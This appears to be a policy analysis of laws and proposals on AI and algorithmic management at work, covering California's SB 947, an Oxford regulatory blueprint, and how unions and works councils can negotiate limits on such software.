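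California already protects employees who refuse work that breaks a safety standard and creates a real and apparent hazard. SB 947 doesn't create a right to refuse, but it forbids employers from using software to violate safety or employment law. If software lowered an employee's score for a protected refusal and her employer suspended her over the score, she could argue that the employer had broken both laws.

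California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act. Once they show that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that let software dismiss 300 people would face $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The commissioner or a prosecutor can also seek punitive damages in court.

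The commissioner can also order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation. Such an order could keep an employee in their job and earning during the dispute, which the EU directive doesn't guarantee.

The bill lost some protections as it moved through the legislature. In June it still covered deactivation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The final duties mention only discipline and termination and protect only employees, so the app drivers whom Proposition 22 treats as contractors probably can't use them. The word "deactivation" remains in one sentence about the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. The version the Senate passed would also have banned software that uses workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to the California State Senate's *CA Senate Approves No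 Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. The final act bans this only where the employer predicts that a worker will exercise a legal right and penalises her for it.

Newsom signed three other laws the same day (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One requires employers to disclose AI's role in certain mass layoffs, another restricts surveillance that infers emotions, and a third generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

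### The Oxford blueprint

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, published a more ambitious plan in June 2026. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, sets out eight options for legislators:

1. Ban monitoring outside work, in private spaces and in conversations with worker representatives, and ban manipulating workers' emotions.
2. Allow algorithmic management only for a short list of purposes, and only if it is proportionate.
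3. Tell workers which systems the employer uses, including how they weigh different factors.
4. Give worker representatives the same information, access to individual data if the workers consent, and the right to bring collective claims.
5. Ban automated dismissal.
6. Give workers a right to accurate decisions.
7. Consult representatives before buying, configuring or changing a system.
8. Assess each system's effects on working conditions every year and publish the results.

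The sixth option would help workers most in contesting a decision. A worker could ask for written reasons, discuss the facts with someone who has authority, and get a human review. The employer would have to correct the decision if the facts or reasons behind it were "erroneous or unlawful". Because an error would be enough, the worker with the faulty scanner wouldn't need to show that her score infringed one of her rights.

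The blueprint requires meaningful human involvement only for dismissals, so software could still issue a warning or cut a worker's hours as long as the worker could contest the decision afterwards. None of its eight options lets a worker refuse an instruction. For enforcement, the blueprint relies heavily on worker representatives, who could sue or complain to data protection authorities, and it doesn't propose a new regulator.

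The second option is the hardest to defend as drafted. Apart from legal obligations and vital interests, it would allow only systems that are "strictly necessary" for the employment contract. A café with eight staff can write its rota on paper, so its scheduling app might be unlawful even if everyone preferred it. The proportionality requirement would deal with harmful systems without banning useful ones.

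### Should the rights follow the software?

Supporters of wider rights argue that workers need an explanation and a review because software affects their livelihoods in ways they can't see, whether or not their employer is a platform. Wolters Kluwer makes this case but also cites the labour law scholar David Cabrelli, who cautions that labour law has several justifications. Two workers may face similar software without needing identical rights, for instance if one can already appeal to a manager. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

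Employers' groups doubt that new rules are needed. According to Pape, BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants the EU to streamline its existing rules (*Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In California, the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties.

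The employers are most convincing on dismissal in Europe. Employees in most EU countries can already challenge an unjustified dismissal in court, whether a manager or a program made the decision, so a guaranteed human decision would add less for them than for a self-employed courier. Existing law regulates rotas, targets and scores much less. Yet these proposals are strictest on dismissal, where European employees already have the most protection, and offer at most an explanation and a review for the rest.

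Regulating the rest means regulating ordinary tools, which Newsom objected to. But Deliveroo's booking calendar in Italy was also a scheduling tool, and a rider could lose most of her week's work on it for being ill. It would be better to regulate software according to how it affects individuals than according to its type. A program that rotates weekend shifts evenly hardly needs a notice, but one that gives the best shifts to people with high scores should come with an explanation of the score and a way to correct it.

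The burden on small firms is a fair concern. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management. The Parliament's request allows for lighter duties for small employers, and the EU consultation directive it builds on doesn't apply to the smallest ones. A café whose software only filled in the rota could meet the duty to inform staff by posting a page on the noticeboard.

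### What unions and works councils can negotiate

Unions can negotiate rules for a particular system without waiting for these laws, and this is easier than writing one rule for every workplace. Aloisi and De Stefano want bargaining to cover a system's design as well as its introduction, because workers have no real influence if they hear about it shortly before installation. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show that this works everywhere, but the result is evidence against the claim that consultation only slows companies down.

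German works councils have the strongest legal position. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to set the daily hours in a rota. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council can delay a system and change its terms but can't always stop it.

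German labour courts generally treat a measure as ineffective against employees if the employer imposed it without the works council's required agreement. If an employer starts using scheduling software without asking the council, an employee may be entitled to refuse an extra shift that the software assigns her. She takes a risk, because she may have misjudged the law. She also needs a works council, which many app couriers can't form after the Federal Labour Court's ruling of January 2026.

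Some American labor agreements limit how employers can use the software's data. The Teamsters union's contract with UPS, the parcel company, bars it from firing a driver solely because of GPS data, unless the driver was dishonest. The rule doesn't let drivers ignore their assigned routes.

Agreements for nurses come closer to a right to override. Some contracts negotiated by the California Nurses Association provide that technology may not limit a nurse's clinical judgment. If software recommends moving a patient the nurse considers too ill to move, she can follow her own assessment. Nurses can win such a clause more easily than warehouse pickers can, because nurses are licensed and professionally responsible for their patients. But pickers also notice problems the software doesn't detect, such as a loose shelf.

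Workers can also get this freedom built into the software. Adams-Prassl describes how the British telecommunications company BT had its repair engineers help design the system that dispatches them. The system cut costs but left the engineers some say over their schedules and room to respond to "unforeseen events". An engineer who finds a road flooded needs to be able to change her plans immediately, and a union agreement could also guarantee that doing so won't lower her score.

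SB 947 lets unions and employers replace its rules with an agreement that explicitly waives the act, sets pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". Because the act doesn't define that protection, a weak union might give up the human check on dismissals in return for a vague promise of fairness, though a strong one could use the waiver to win a right to override the software.
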